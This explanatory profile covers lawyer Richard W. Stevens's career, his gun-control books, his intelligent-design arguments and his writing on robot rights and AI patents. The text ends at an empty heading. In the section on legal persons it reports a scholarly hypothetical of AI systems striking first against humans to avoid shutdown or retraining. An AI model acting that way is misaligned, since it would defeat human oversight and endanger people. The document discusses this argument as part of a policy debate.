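# Richard W. Stevens: lawyer, author and Mind Matters writer on artificial intelligence

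## What did Richard W. Stevens do as a lawyer and author before he wrote about AI?

Richard W. Stevens is an American lawyer and author, now retiring from practice, who writes about artificial intelligence for Mind Matters, the news and commentary site of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He is a Fellow of the Center, which is part of the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. He spent most of his career in civil litigation. He also edited the manual of jury instructions for civil trials in Washington, D.C., and wrote or co-wrote two books against gun control. He is not W. Richard Stevens, who wrote well-known books on Unix and network programming and died in 1999.

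Nearly all the biographical detail comes from Stevens himself or from organisations he works with. The fullest accounts are the author's note under his Mind Matters article *Why Don’t Robots Have Rights?* and a podcast interview with the engineer Robert J. Marks, published by Mind Matters News as *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism*. Despite its title, the interview is mostly about law. Marks recorded it soon after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

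### From software to litigation

Stevens began college at the University of Southern California, then transferred to the University of California, San Diego, where he earned a degree in computer science. He was 20 or 21 when he transferred and recalls that he was not considering law school at the time. He worked in software for a time, though he does not say where or when, and then earned a law degree with high honors from the University of San Diego, a separate institution from UC San Diego.

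Few dates are available. In the interview Stevens mentioned what he had learned "in 33 years", which would put the start of his practice around 1990. He also recalled a case about a power-plant explosion "back in 1987", when he was the junior lawyer and his seniors sent him to a microfilm repository to search about 100,000 pages, where he found nothing. The two recollections are consistent if the explosion happened in 1987 and the lawsuit came later, or if 33 was approximate.

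Stevens practised in California and Washington, D.C., in civil litigation and in administrative law, which covers disputes with government agencies. He also taught legal research and writing at the law schools of George Washington University and George Mason University. He specialised in dispositive motions and appellate briefs. A dispositive motion is a request for a judge to end a case, or part of one, without a trial. A defendant may argue, for example, that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true, or that the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide. An appellate brief is a written argument to a higher court about whether the lower court made a legal mistake.

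Much of this is desk work, and Stevens sometimes did it for other lawyers to present. When he spoke to Marks, he had just written the arguments for another lawyer's brief to the Arizona Supreme Court, and he expected to spend half a day more matching each factual statement to a document and page. He concluded from the job that whoever has the simplest story wins, even against an opponent whose complicated story is true. He also found that lawyers can hardly predict judges, since he had both won and lost cases on reasoning that neither side had offered.

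### The D.C. jury instructions

Jurors in a civil trial decide what happened, but the judge has to tell them what the law requires the plaintiff to prove and how sure they must be before they find for her. Pattern jury instructions are standard wordings for these explanations. A lawyer preparing for trial adapts them to the case and proposes the result to the judge, who decides what the jurors will hear.

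The standard jury instructions for civil trials in Washington, D.C. come from LexisNexis' *Standardized Civil Jury Instructions for the District of Columbia*, a manual first published in 1941 as the "Blue Book". It prints each instruction with the legal authorities behind it and comments for practitioners. LexisNexis says that Stevens and the District's judges and lawyers review and edit the text. In 2023, Stevens said he had been its editor for 25 years, so if his count is right, he had started by 1998. He remembers writing the book in a law library in Alexandria, Virginia.

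The manual's 26 chapters run from instructions before trial to landlord and tenant. Chapter 17 covers defamation and chapter 23 covers products liability, and Stevens later applied both areas of law to chatbots. A general manual of civil law has to cover both, so the overlap is weak evidence about where his interest in AI came from.

### *Dial 911 and Die*

Stevens's first known book for a general audience was *Dial 911 and Die*, published in 1999 by Jews for the Preservation of Firearms Ownership (JPFO), a gun-rights group that Aaron Zelman founded in 1989. JPFO sold the book for $11.95 a copy or $349.95 for a case of 58, and urged readers to pass copies to talk-show hosts, libraries and local leaders of the National Rifle Association. The group had already used the title for a short 1992 report, *Dial 911 and Die!*, in which Zelman and Jay Simkin made the same case using about ten court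 decisions.

Stevens extended it to the whole country in *Dial 911 ... and Die*. The book site Literal describes a 271-page book with a short chapter for each of the 50 states and others for Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands, the District of Columbia and Canada. The chapters set out the statutes and court decisions on whether the police owe a citizen protection, with full citations in the footnotes. Most also retell a case from a published opinion in which someone relied on calling the police and no help came. Stevens also included 45 stories of people who defended themselves before any officer could have arrived.

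The book centres on the public duty doctrine, under which the police owe protection to the public at large and generally not to a particular individual. A plaintiff who claims negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty, so a victim cannot recover damages for a police failure if the police owed their duty only to the public.

Zelman and Simkin describe several of the cases. In March 1975, Carolyn Warren called the Washington police because two men had broken into her house and were attacking a housemate. Officers knocked at the front door, got no answer and left. Warren called again, and the police told her they would respond. Thinking they had returned, she called out to her housemate, which revealed her location to the men. They held three women for fourteen hours, raping and beating them. The District's courts ruled that the police had owed Warren no legal duty to protect her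 as an individual.

New York's highest court had ruled the same way in 1968 against Linda Riss, whose former boyfriend had threatened her for months while she begged the police for help. The day after her last plea, a man he had hired threw lye in her face and blinded her in one eye. The court reasoned that judges should not decide how a city spends its limited police resources, and that only the legislature could create a right to protection. California's legislature had passed a statute barring claims against public bodies for failing to provide sufficient police protection. The result is much the same from state to state, but the legal grounds differ, which is a fair reason for writing the book one jurisdiction at a time.

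### Is the legal claim right?

The slogan is largely accurate as a statement of American law in 1999, but it is broader than the rule. Courts make an exception where the police have a "special relationship" with the victim, though they define that relationship differently. In the decisions that Zelman and Simkin quote, a North Carolina court found such a relationship where the victim is in custody or the police have promised to protect a particular person. The District of Columbia's court of appeals required more than an officer's promise. The police must have specifically undertaken to protect someone who then specifically relied on that undertaking, or have used that person's help in enforcing the law.

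Pellicciotti (1989), in *Police Civil Liability for Failure To Protect*, found that the exception applied only in rare cases involving a court order or a person collaborating with the police, and only if officers were reasonably aware of the danger. He also found that some courts were turning against the doctrine itself because they saw it as sovereign immunity (the old rule that governments cannot be sued without their consent) under another name. This is consistent with JPFO's wording, which refers to "nearly every" state.

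Federal constitutional law is consistent with the state cases. Harvard's *Failure to Protect Basics*, a teaching page that condenses a 1995 law review note by Susanne Browne, describes the leading case, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). County officials had repeated reports that a father was beating his small son Joshua but did not permanently remove the boy. The father then beat him into a coma, causing severe brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause restrains the state's own conduct but does not require the state to protect people from one another. According to Browne, the clause still requires the state to protect people in its custody, and the state may be liable where its own conduct created or increased the danger. She thought the Equal Protection Clause was more promising for victims of domestic violence, if they could prove that police deliberately gave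 them less protection than other assault victims.

The police still owe a duty to the public even when a victim has no right to sue them for failing to protect him. A police force can have orders to answer emergency calls and can discipline an officer who ignores one. JPFO therefore overstated the point when it told readers that in most places the police "do not even have to come when you call".

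### From the doctrine to gun control

Stevens's publisher promoted the book by arguing that people accept gun control because they believe the police will protect them. According to this argument, the belief is a myth because the police have no such duty, and no rational person who saw through it would agree to be disarmed. JPFO called this the one argument that destroys the "logical root" of gun control.

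The argument shifts midway from liability to safety, but whether a victim can sue is little evidence of how often the police deter or interrupt crime. A city that is immune from such suits might still have fast patrol cars. JPFO also claimed that police mostly investigate after the event, but a collection of court opinions can't establish how often that is so, because people sue over failures, not rescues. The 45 stories of self-defence have the opposite bias, since Stevens chose them for their success. Judging a particular gun law would also require evidence on failed defences, accidents, suicides, and the crimes that the law made easier or harder to commit.

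So the doctrine seriously weakens one argument for gun control, that nobody needs a gun because the police will be there. It doesn't refute supporters' other arguments, which are about how many people guns kill.

The Riss case offers a better argument for Stevens's side, one that needs no statistics. Judge Keating, dissenting, pointed out that Linda Riss had carried no weapon because New York law forbade it. The city had made her depend on the police and then denied all responsibility for her. It seems unfair for a government to take away one means of protection and refuse to answer for the other. That unfairness could be cured either by letting people carry weapons or by making the government liable, and Keating's complaint was that the city would not answer for the harm. Pellicciotti also wanted governments to be liable, under the same negligence law as everyone else, and did not expect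 this to ruin them. Sarah Thompson, a physician who endorsed Stevens's book, favoured both self-defence and reform of the doctrine. Zelman and Simkin thought the doctrine unavoidable, because a force large enough to protect everybody would amount to a police state, and they concluded that every law-abiding adult should be free to carry a concealed gun without a licence. To reach that conclusion from the no-duty rule, they needed the extra premise that the rule cannot or should not change.

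### *Death by "Gun Control"*

Zelman and Stevens turned from individual victims to genocide in *Death by Gun Control: The Human Cost of Victim Disarmament*. Mazel Freedom Press, based like JPFO in Hartford, Wisconsin, published the book in 2001. Its formula is that hatred plus government plus disarmed civilians equals genocide. JPFO promoted it with a chart of nine regimes, their gun laws, and the number of civilians each had killed.

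| Government | Years of killing | Civilians killed, by the chart's count | Oldest gun law listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Turkey | 1915–1917 | 1–1.5 million | 1866 |
| Soviet Union | 1929–1945 | 20 million | 1918 |
| Nazi Germany and occupied Europe | 1933–1945 | 20 million | 1928 |
| Nationalist China | 1927–1949 | 10 million | 1914 |
| Communist China | 1949–1976, in three periods | 20–35 million | 1951 |
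| Guatemala | 1960–1981 | 100,000–200,000 | 1932 |
| Uganda | 1971–1979 | 300,000 | 1955 |
| Cambodia | 1975–1979 | 2 million | 1938 |
| Rwanda | 1994 | 800,000 | 1979 |

The rows add up to between 74 and 90 million deaths, about half of the 170 million that JPFO attributes to "evil governments" in the same text. A more serious weakness is that the chart includes only mass killings. It omits countries that registered guns for decades and killed nobody, so it cannot show that gun laws raise the risk. The dates are also a problem for the argument, because in eight of the nine cases the oldest law came five to 49 years before the killing, and several of the regimes had inherited their laws from earlier governments with other purposes. Defenders can reply that inheritance is the danger, since a harmless government can build a register that a murderous one later uses.

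Scholars have argued mostly about Germany. Harcourt (2004), in *On Gun Registration, the NRA, Adolf Hitler, and Nazi Gun Laws*, addressed the Nazi comparison as gun-rights groups in general used it, including in two earlier JPFO books. Harcourt, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, distrusted the partisans on every side and compared the German statutes himself. In 1919 the new republic banned private guns altogether. A 1928 law replaced the ban with permits for acquiring or carrying any firearm. The Nazi law of March 1938 loosened the rules for most Germans. It dropped the acquisition permit for rifles, shotguns and ammunition, exempted holders of hunting licences and many party officials, and extended carry permits from one year to three. (JPFO's English translation of the 1928 law also gives three years, which Harcourt identified as an error.) The same 1938 law barred Jews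 from gun manufacture, and a decree that November forbade them to own any weapon, including truncheons.

Harcourt concluded that the Nazis favoured less gun control than their predecessors for citizens they trusted, but disarmed and murdered the Jews. He called this reading preliminary and thought it absurd to assign the Nazi treatment of Jews to either side of the American gun debate. He also complained that historians had hardly studied the subject; the standard works on the period do not mention the gun laws. An article on the History News Network, a history commentary site, relies on Harcourt and goes further, dismissing as senseless the idea that Jews could have stopped the Holocaust with more guns.

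The other side has a substantial case. Kopel's *Lethal Laws* (1995) reviews JPFO's earlier book of the same name, which printed the gun statutes of seven countries where genocide took place. David Kopel works for the Independence Institute, a research group, and later praised Zelman and Stevens's book as one of the best on the right to bear arms, so he is not neutral. His review is still more careful than the formula. He notes that the Nazis began searching opponents' homes for weapons soon after taking power, and kept the 1928 law for five years because it evidently served them. He thinks armed resistance saved lives. He cites a group of Armenians who retreated into the hills in 1915 and held off Turkish troops until the British and French rescued 4,000 of them, and the Jewish revolts at Sobibor and Treblinka, which led both camps to close early. The Armenian example is an imperfect comparison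 because the survivors also had ground they could defend and allies near enough to rescue them.

Kopel had doubts of his own. He observed that Chinese peasants were far too poor to buy guns, whatever the law said. For much the same reason, he was unsure that repealing Guatemala's gun laws would have saved its elected government in 1954.

Kopel and Harcourt describe the 1938 law in opposite terms. Kopel lists its handgun permit and its ban on sales to people under 18 as added controls. But the 1928 law had already required a permit for every firearm, including handguns, and had refused permits to anyone under twenty. Harcourt is right on that point, and the "stricter handgun laws" in JPFO's chart look like a mistake.

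Stephen Halbrook, a lawyer who has litigated for gun owners, offers the reply that holds up best against Harcourt's article. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, which published his book *Gun Control in the Third Reich* in 2013, the German interior minister ordered officials a year before Hitler took power to keep the registration records safe from "radical elements", and the records then passed to the Nazi government, which used them to disarm its opponents. This is compatible with everything Harcourt found, because a regime can relax the rules for its supporters while using the old lists against its opponents. It supports a warning about registers in the wrong hands. That is a much weaker claim than that disarmament is one of three ingredients of genocide, and weaker still than Kopel's endorsement, which called gun control a "necessary precondition".

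### *Investigation Defense* and the count of books

Stevens's next known book came more than twenty years later, when he was already writing about AI. Marks announced it as forthcoming in the 2023 interview, and the author's note at Mind Matters lists it as *Investigation Defense: What to Do When They Question You* (2024).

According to the same note, it is his fifth book, and he wrote or co-wrote the four earlier ones, which the note doesn't name. *Dial 911 and Die* and *Death by "Gun Control"* are two of them. The third is probably the jury-instructions manual, since Stevens says he both wrote and edited it, but the fourth is unidentified.

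## How did he come to write about AI, and what is his place at the Walter Bradley Center?

Stevens came to AI from intelligent design, the view that a designing intelligence explains features of living things better than unguided evolution. By 2009 he was arguing that animals depend on a kind of software that mutation could not have produced. His first articles for Mind Matters, in early 2021, were about minds and animal behaviour, and within months he was writing about robots and the law. He is not known to have explained why he took up AI, so this account rests mainly on the order of his articles.

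### The Institute, the Center and intelligent design

Bruce Chapman, a former Reagan administration official, and the writer George Gilder started the Discovery Institute around 1990. It works on several areas of public policy but is best known for promoting intelligent design. In 2018 it opened the Walter Bradley Center, with Robert J. Marks as the first director, and launched Mind Matters. Marks is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University in Texas. The Center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineer who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early book in the intelligent design movement.

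A fundraising note under Mind Matters articles describes the Center's purpose as covering the benefits and challenges of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Human exceptionalism is the belief that humans differ in kind from animals and machines and have a special worth. So the Center starts from the view that a machine could never be the equal of a person, which is one of the questions its writers discuss. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it would be surprising if the Center concluded otherwise.

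Mainstream scientists reject intelligent design. The US National Academy of Sciences and the American Association for the Advancement of Science hold that it is not science because it offers no testable account of how or when a designer acted. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), eleven parents sued the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, for requiring that biology students hear a statement presenting intelligent design as an alternative to Darwin's theory. After a six-week trial, Judge John E. Jones III also ruled that intelligent design is not science. He found that it cannot be separated from its creationist origins and that the board's policy violated the constitutional ban on establishing a religion.

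The Discovery Institute replied that it had opposed the board's policy, and that Jones should have stopped at the board members' religious motives, which were enough to decide the case. It also complained that he took most of his discussion of the science from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The point about motives is a reasonable legal argument, though both sides had argued at length over whether intelligent design was science. Voters had replaced most of the board before the ruling, and the new members did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed it. Scientists had rejected intelligent design before the case, and their rejection doesn't depend on it.

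### Biological software

Stevens published "Can Evolution Make New Biological Software?" in 2009 in the *Creation Research Society Quarterly*, a creationist journal. Two years later he wrote a popular version, "Biological Software," for the Christian magazine *Salvo*. His example was the iPod of the time, which had a USB connector but could not print. Connecting it to a printer with a cable was no use without a driver, the program that tells a device how to work the printer.

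Stevens argued that a leg also needs a software driver. To walk, an animal has to lift the leg, extend it, stop, apply pressure and reverse, in time with its other legs. He reasoned that any such series of steps is an algorithm, and that the only known way to carry one out is to store instructions and then fetch, decode and execute them one after another. Software typically needs many lines in place at once before it does anything, so a mutant born with a new limb but no program for it would carry a useless weight, and natural selection would remove it. He thought it too improbable to believe that mutation would supply the limb and the program together.

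Stevens brought the argument to Mind Matters in February 2021 in *Random Evolution Doesn’t Produce Algorithmic Functions in Animals*. This time he asked readers to imagine waking up with roller skates in place of feet, and applied the idea to the evolution of birds from dinosaurs. A reptile given a full set of wings would be doomed, he wrote, because it could no longer walk and would not know how to fly. He had searched the *Encyclopedia of Evolution* (2002) and found no substantive explanation of where behaviours come from.

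The comparison with computers fails because an animal has no separate set of stored instructions that it loads into its legs. The pattern for walking lies in the connections between nerve cells in the spinal cord and brain, which grow along with the limb and adjust as the animal uses it. So a mutation that makes a leg slightly longer does not require a second mutation to change how the animal controls it.

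Stevens also gets the anatomy wrong in his bird example. He wrote that "legs became wings", but the dinosaurs that gave rise to birds already walked on their hind legs, and they kept those legs while their arms changed. They could also move their arms before they had wings. A partial wing with partial control can still be useful. Young partridges, for example, flap wings too small for flight to help them run up steep slopes. Stevens has a stronger point when he complains that popular accounts of evolution dwell on bones and feathers and neglect behaviour, which rarely fossilises. Biologists are also a long way from a full account of how genes build the circuits for flight, but Stevens's argument requires the problem to be insoluble.

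### The dispute over Avida

The argument would be hard to defend if software could evolve in a computer. Avida is research software in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that can perform certain tasks get more processor time, so they leave more copies. The intelligent design movement had been attacking Avida for years before Stevens joined in. *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* (2019), an earlier Mind Matters article, argued that Avida had ended up demonstrating the need for design.

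Stevens's own attack, *Why Software Cannot Just Evolve*, came out in the first half of 2021. It was aimed at a Michigan State University press release about the work of Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2019), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*. The release announced the first evolution of associative learning in an artificial organism without a brain, and presented this as a key to better AI. Taken together with his Salvo article and the earlier Mind Matters piece, the case against Avida has four steps:

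1. A program works only if all its essential instructions are present and in order.
2. Random changes to a working program almost always break it. Stevens used BASIC, an old beginners' language, for his demonstration.
3. Selection cannot improve a program that doesn't run, so it has nothing to work on until a complete new function appears by luck.
4. If useful programs do appear in Avida, its human designers must have supplied what mutation could not.

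The second step is true of BASIC, where a single wrong character can stop a program, but Avida uses a different language. In an angry post on the programmers' forum Code Project, a pseudonymous member, hpcoder2, pointed out that researchers had known since the 1980s that ordinary programs do not evolve in this way. The biologist Tom Ray avoided the problem by designing a language in which every instruction does something, whatever input it gets, and Avida builds on his work. A random change in Avida therefore often leaves a program that still runs and behaves a little differently. The forum post is a poor authority, but its description of Avida's language is correct.

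Even ordinary software is less fragile than Stevens supposed. *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, a dissertation, presents evidence that small random changes to real programs often leave them fully functional, including when the changes accumulate. The experiments began with human-written programs, so they are evidence against the second step but not about where programs come from.

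The third step is the important one, and an Avida experiment published in 2003 tested it directly. The researchers rewarded programs for nine logical functions, from simple to hard. The hardest evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where it was the only function rewarded. So Stevens is right that a complex function is very unlikely to appear in one leap, but it can evolve in steps if simpler functions are useful along the way. Pontes and colleagues found the same pattern in behaviour. Their digital organisms started out unable to move or learn, and simpler ways of following a trail of nutrients evolved before the more complex ones that depended on them.

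People wrote Avida and chose its rewards. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida (2014)*, a post on the pro-evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, explains that they also wrote the code the first programs use to copy themselves. Avida therefore cannot show how the first self-copying thing arose. But choosing a reward is different from writing the solution. Discover (2005) reported that when the physicist Chris Adami rewarded programs for adding numbers, they evolved methods that baffled him and that he had not put there. In nature nobody has to hand out rewards, because an animal that finds more food leaves more young. Whether an organ or behaviour had useful intermediate stages has to be studied case by case, since no computer experiment can settle it for all of them.

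Stevens's title is easier to defend as a statement about engineering. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), a review of the field, found that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention, and concluded that the problem was computationally too hard for the methods then in use. This was a limit on what people had managed with computers, whereas living things had far larger populations and billions of years to evolve.

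### Minds and mirrors

The oldest article in Stevens's archive at Mind Matters is *Why the Idea That the Human Mind Is an Illusion Doesn’t Work*, from January 2021. In it he described a woman standing between two parallel mirrors. She sees a long row of reflections, each smaller and dimmer than the last and every other one reversed, as physics predicts. A stranger looking at a photograph of the scene will see the same row. Stevens argued that if thoughts were illusions, there would be no reason for the reflections to follow rules or for two people to agree about them.

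This is a fair argument against someone who thinks the outside world is imaginary, but Stevens aimed it at the neuroscientist Sam Harris and the biologist Francis Crick, and neither holds that view. Harris calls free will and the sense of being a self illusions. Crick thought that a mind is the activity of nerve cells, which assumes that nerve cells are real.

The sequel, *The Infinity Mirror Trap* (2021), disputes the idea that physical causes fix every thought. Stevens demanded that a determinist trace the woman's thoughts back through a chain of causes, in principle to the Big Bang. Since brain scanners show blood oxygen and voltages but not the content of thoughts, he concluded that no such chain had been found and that determinism fails. He also argued that either physics put the woman between the mirrors or it made her brain believe she was there, and that determinism provides no way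 to tell which.

But a determinist doesn't have to choose. Light leaves the lamp, bounces between the mirrors and enters the woman's eyes, and her brain responds. Her position is one link in that chain. Failing to trace a cause, as often happens with the weather, doesn't show that there isn't one. The claim about scanners was also too strong. By 2011 researchers had reconstructed blurry versions of film clips from brain scans of people watching them. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer whom Stevens quoted as a determinist, had allowed for "a purely random set of accidents" alongside fixed laws.

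These articles are hardly about computers, but they bear on AI. If thinking is something matter does in a brain, it is hard to see why matter arranged differently could never do it. In early 2021 Stevens still called it "a fair question" whether consciousness and human reason are algorithmic. He has since said much more firmly that machines cannot match human judgment.

### The turn to AI and law

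His first known article about an AI product in everyday use appeared soon after the Avida piece. It was about cars that brake for no reason, and he wrote it because a close relative's new Honda had suddenly slowed from 45 to 20 miles an hour without her touching the pedal. The incident may have moved him from the theory of software to the harm it does, though he doesn't say so.

He then began a three-part series on Ryan Abbott's book *The Reasonable Robot* (2019), prompted by a June 2021 podcast in which Abbott, a physician and law professor, discussed whether a robot could be arrested, hold a patent or pay income tax. It was Stevens's first work at Mind Matters to combine the two fields he had trained in.

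It also showed the distrust of government that runs through his gun books. Stevens called the tax question the "scariest" of the three because he saw it as a step towards central control of human life. In later articles he denied that AI could run an economy and called some of the Asilomar AI Principles, a statement of AI ethics endorsed by more than a thousand researchers, "velvet glove power-grabbers". By 2023 he was writing that existing law could deal with harmful bots, and discussing patents and AI libel with Marks on the Center's podcast.

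It is not clear when Stevens became a Fellow. The author's note under his 2021 articles is the same as the one under his recent articles and mentions his 2024 book, so it must have been added later. Mind Matters describes him in its summaries of the podcasts with Marks as an attorney, an author or a legal expert, but not as a Fellow, which is weak evidence that he received the title afterwards. His visible work for the Center is as a columnist and podcast guest.

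Half of the 14 oldest articles in Stevens's archive are about the mind or animal behaviour. From late 2024 to January 2026 he published 20 articles, a little more than one a month, and only three were mainly about these subjects. In one he compares the human body with a ship, drawing on his late father's work as a naval engineer, and in another he asks where a dog's instincts are stored. The rest are mostly about AI and the law, or about technology he considers dangerous. In 2025 he covered autonomous weapons, a court ruling on the use of books to train the chatbot Claude, and a deepfake video in which a dead man appeared to address his killer in court. He also warned students about Microsoft's Copilot after it failed to correct a mistaken belief of his while he was writing the article.

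His latest known piece, *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), replies to Louis Rosenberg, head of the company Unanimous AI. Rosenberg had explained scepticism about AI as a kind of grieving, in which people who dread being outthought by machines first deny that it could happen. Stevens objected that denialism means rejecting established facts, while denial is a way of coping with distress, and that Rosenberg had shifted from one to the other without naming anyone guilty of either. He called this poisoning the well, and worried that name-calling would stop the two camps from working together on AI ethics and on safeguards against crime.

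He is right about the logic, since a critic's state of mind doesn't affect whether the criticism is true. But two of the opinions Rosenberg had complained about, that rapid progress was ending and that building bigger models had stopped producing better results, have turned out to be wrong. Stevens endorsed neither, and invited his opponents to refute such claims if they could.

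## Does he think a machine can hold rights, invent or judge?

Stevens thinks that a machine cannot hold rights, a view he bases on religious grounds. He also thinks it cannot invent anything, because he regards AI as a tool. He doubts that it could judge any but the simplest cases, because he thinks human judgment is non-computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure could reproduce it.

### The reply to Jonny Thomson

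In October 2022 Jonny Thomson, who teaches philosophy in Oxford, asked in the online magazine Big Think why robots don't have rights. He argued that people owe more care to animals that can feel more and are more intelligent, and that advanced robots should be judged the same way. Stevens replied on Mind Matters the next month. He granted, for the sake of argument, that in 50 years robots might seem as intelligent and emotional as mammals, but he still opposed giving them rights.

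His first objection was that both of Thomson's measures are subjective. Somebody has to decide what counts as intelligence and how to test for it, and a robot programmed to excel at the SAT, the American college entrance test, is not necessarily as intelligent as a person who does badly at it. Feelings are even harder to judge, because an observer can go only by what the robot says and does, and its makers can program that. This last point is a good one and applies even more to today's chatbots, which learned to write from the words of people who have feelings. But something can be hard to measure without being subjective. Whether a dog is in pain, for example, doesn't depend on what the vet thinks. So Stevens has shown that people could be wrong about a robot's feelings, either by believing in feelings it doesn't have or by missing feelings it does have.

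He then argued that rights need an objective source, and found it in natural rights, which humans have because of what they are, whatever governments or other people decide. He quoted John Locke and the Declaration of Independence, and traced these rights to a Creator who made humans in his image. In his view, nobody can lose these rights by seeming too stupid or unfeeling to deserve them.

The argument depends on religion here, and readers who don't share the belief have no reason to accept the source. But an objective basis for rights doesn't have to be religious. Some philosophers base rights on interests, such as the interest in not suffering, which a creature has whether or not anyone notices. Stevens partly does the same when he derives the right to liberty from people's need for it to thrive and to love, and the right to property from the fact that it lets them prosper. Those reasons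 would apply to any being with the same needs.

Stevens gave three reasons why robots have no natural rights:

- They are not human, and nothing that humans make is equivalent to a human.
- God did not create them and so, "as best we can surmise", is not concerned about them.
- They have no nature of their own, and no abilities beyond what their designers imagined, so liberty and property mean nothing to them.

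The first of these mostly restates the conclusion, and the second is theology. The third is partly a factual claim, and the part about abilities is wrong. Modern AI systems acquire most of their abilities in training, and their makers often discover them only by testing. But having unexpected abilities is not the same as having interests, so Stevens may still be right that present systems have nothing at stake.

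Finally, he warned that if rights depend on capacities, people in power could decide that some humans lack enough of them. This happened in 1927, when the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, whom officials had judged feeble-minded. But a capacity can be sufficient for rights without being necessary. A country could give rights to every human being and also to anything else that can suffer, without taking any from newborns or dementia patients. Laws against cruelty to animals already work roughly like this. The new rights could still conflict with human ones, but that is a reason to limit them.

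### Legal persons without natural rights

Robots could lack natural rights and still have legal ones. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, although humans made them and nobody thinks they were created in God's image. Morgan, in *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, applied the idea of legal personhood to the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors could in principle charge Uber but not the car, because only Uber is a legal person. Stevens could reply that a company is a group of humans acting together. That is a sensible reason for treating companies differently from robots, but it concerns what is useful to people, not creation.

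In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI legal rights because they would be useful. They imagine AI systems that have their own goals and that humans may switch off or retrain at will. Each side then does best by striking first, whatever the other does. If the systems could own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, both sides would gain from continuing to trade, which would give them a reason to keep the peace. The argument requires the systems to have fairly stable goals and to trust human courts, but not to be conscious.

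Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale argue the opposite in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024). They think robot rights are best compared to corporate rights, which in their view have strengthened capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Rights for machines would help the companies behind them escape responsibility. This is the more pressing concern for now, since a firm could assign its riskiest business to a machine that owns almost nothing, leaving victims with nobody to sue who could pay. This argument would also have served Stevens better than theology, because he wants the people who make AI to answer for what it does.

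### Arrest, patents and taxes

Stevens considered the legal status of robots in his 2021 series on Ryan Abbott. Abbott holds that the law should usually not discriminate between AI and human behaviour, according to the page for IEEE Spectrum's podcast *Fixing the Future*.

Discussing arrest in an article under Mind Matters' *criminal justice* tag, Stevens observed that anyone can forcibly detain a robot, as happens in many films. He thought the important thing was to hold people accountable for software designed to steal, damage or kill. This covers criminals who use AI, but not deaths that nobody intended. Homicide still requires a mind, although Daily Journal's *No box for robot* (2026) explains that California now reports a driverless car's traffic violations to the manufacturer's regulator.

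In *Can a Robot Hold a Patent?* (Mind Matters, 2021), Stevens argued that humans are the "first cause" of anything an AI system produces, because they build the hardware, write the software, supply the data, define success and start the machine. He was replying to Abbott, who had written that AI sometimes "functionally automates conception", meaning it does the part of the work that makes someone an inventor. Stevens's argument is too broad, because it would also make a teacher the inventor of whatever her students invent.

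He also wrote, mistakenly, that a corporation cannot be granted a patent. A corporation cannot be an inventor, but inventors routinely assign their rights to companies, and the Patent Office can grant the patent directly to the company. Stevens and Abbott did agree that an AI system's owner should own what the system produces, just as the owner of a bread machine owns the loaf.

They disagreed most about taxes. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), Abbott and Bogenschneider expected automation to cause heavy job losses and worsen inequality, and argued that tax policy was getting too little attention in the debate. In his later book, Abbott pointed out that American employers pay payroll taxes on workers but can deduct the cost of machines, so a firm may save tax by automating even when the machine is no better than the worker. To remove that advantage, he suggested higher sales and property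 taxes, or higher taxes on capital or on businesses that make more profit with fewer workers, none of which would make the robot itself a taxpayer.

In Mind Matters' *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2021), Stevens replied with Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices convey knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, which no central authority can gather. He added that firms would change their behaviour to avoid a new tax, that spending the proceeds would have its own side effects, and that politicians would favour some industries over others. These are serious objections to a tax on "technological unemployment", because an official would have to work out which jobs a machine had destroyed. They are weaker against Abbott's main aim, because if the tax code already favours machines, it already distorts the prices that Hayek wanted people to rely on.

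### The Thaler ruling

Stephen Thaler, who runs Imagination Engines, applied for two US patents and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. The Patent Office refused, and on August 5, 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed. The court held that Congress had allowed only a natural person to be an inventor. It added, as ABA Journal's *AI system can't be an inventor under US patent law* reported, that it was not deciding whether people could patent inventions they had made with AI's help.

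In Mind Matters' *US Federal court rules* (2022), Stevens correctly noted that the court had interpreted a word in a statute and avoided the question of whether machines can create. He answered that question himself, arguing that Thaler's team should get the credit for what DABUS produced, just as a man, not his shovel, gets the credit for digging a hole.

The comparison works for Thaler, who both built DABUS and used it, but not when the builder and the user are different people. The man who digs the hole didn't make the shovel, so by that comparison the credit goes to the user, but by Stevens's "first cause" argument it goes to the engineers. Stevens also thought that Thaler could have listed himself as the inventor and perhaps received the patents. But Thaler maintained that DABUS had conceived both inventions alone, so he could hardly have sworn that he had conceived them himself.

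Stevens was wrong to write that courts in Australia and South Africa had approved Thaler's application. Australia had already reversed its approval, as Lewis Silkin's *US Appeal court rules against DABUS AI system as an inventor* (2022) noted. Foley & Lardner (2022) listed South Africa as the only exception to the refusals, and explained that the country doesn't examine the substance of patent applications.

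The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023, and his case still appears to be the governing decision in 2026. In November 2025 the Patent Office replaced its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. An invention can be patented only if a human conceived it, which means forming a definite and complete idea of it, but it doesn't matter how much AI helped. This is close to Stevens's position, except that he assumes there is always a human inventor.

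### Box checks and belief

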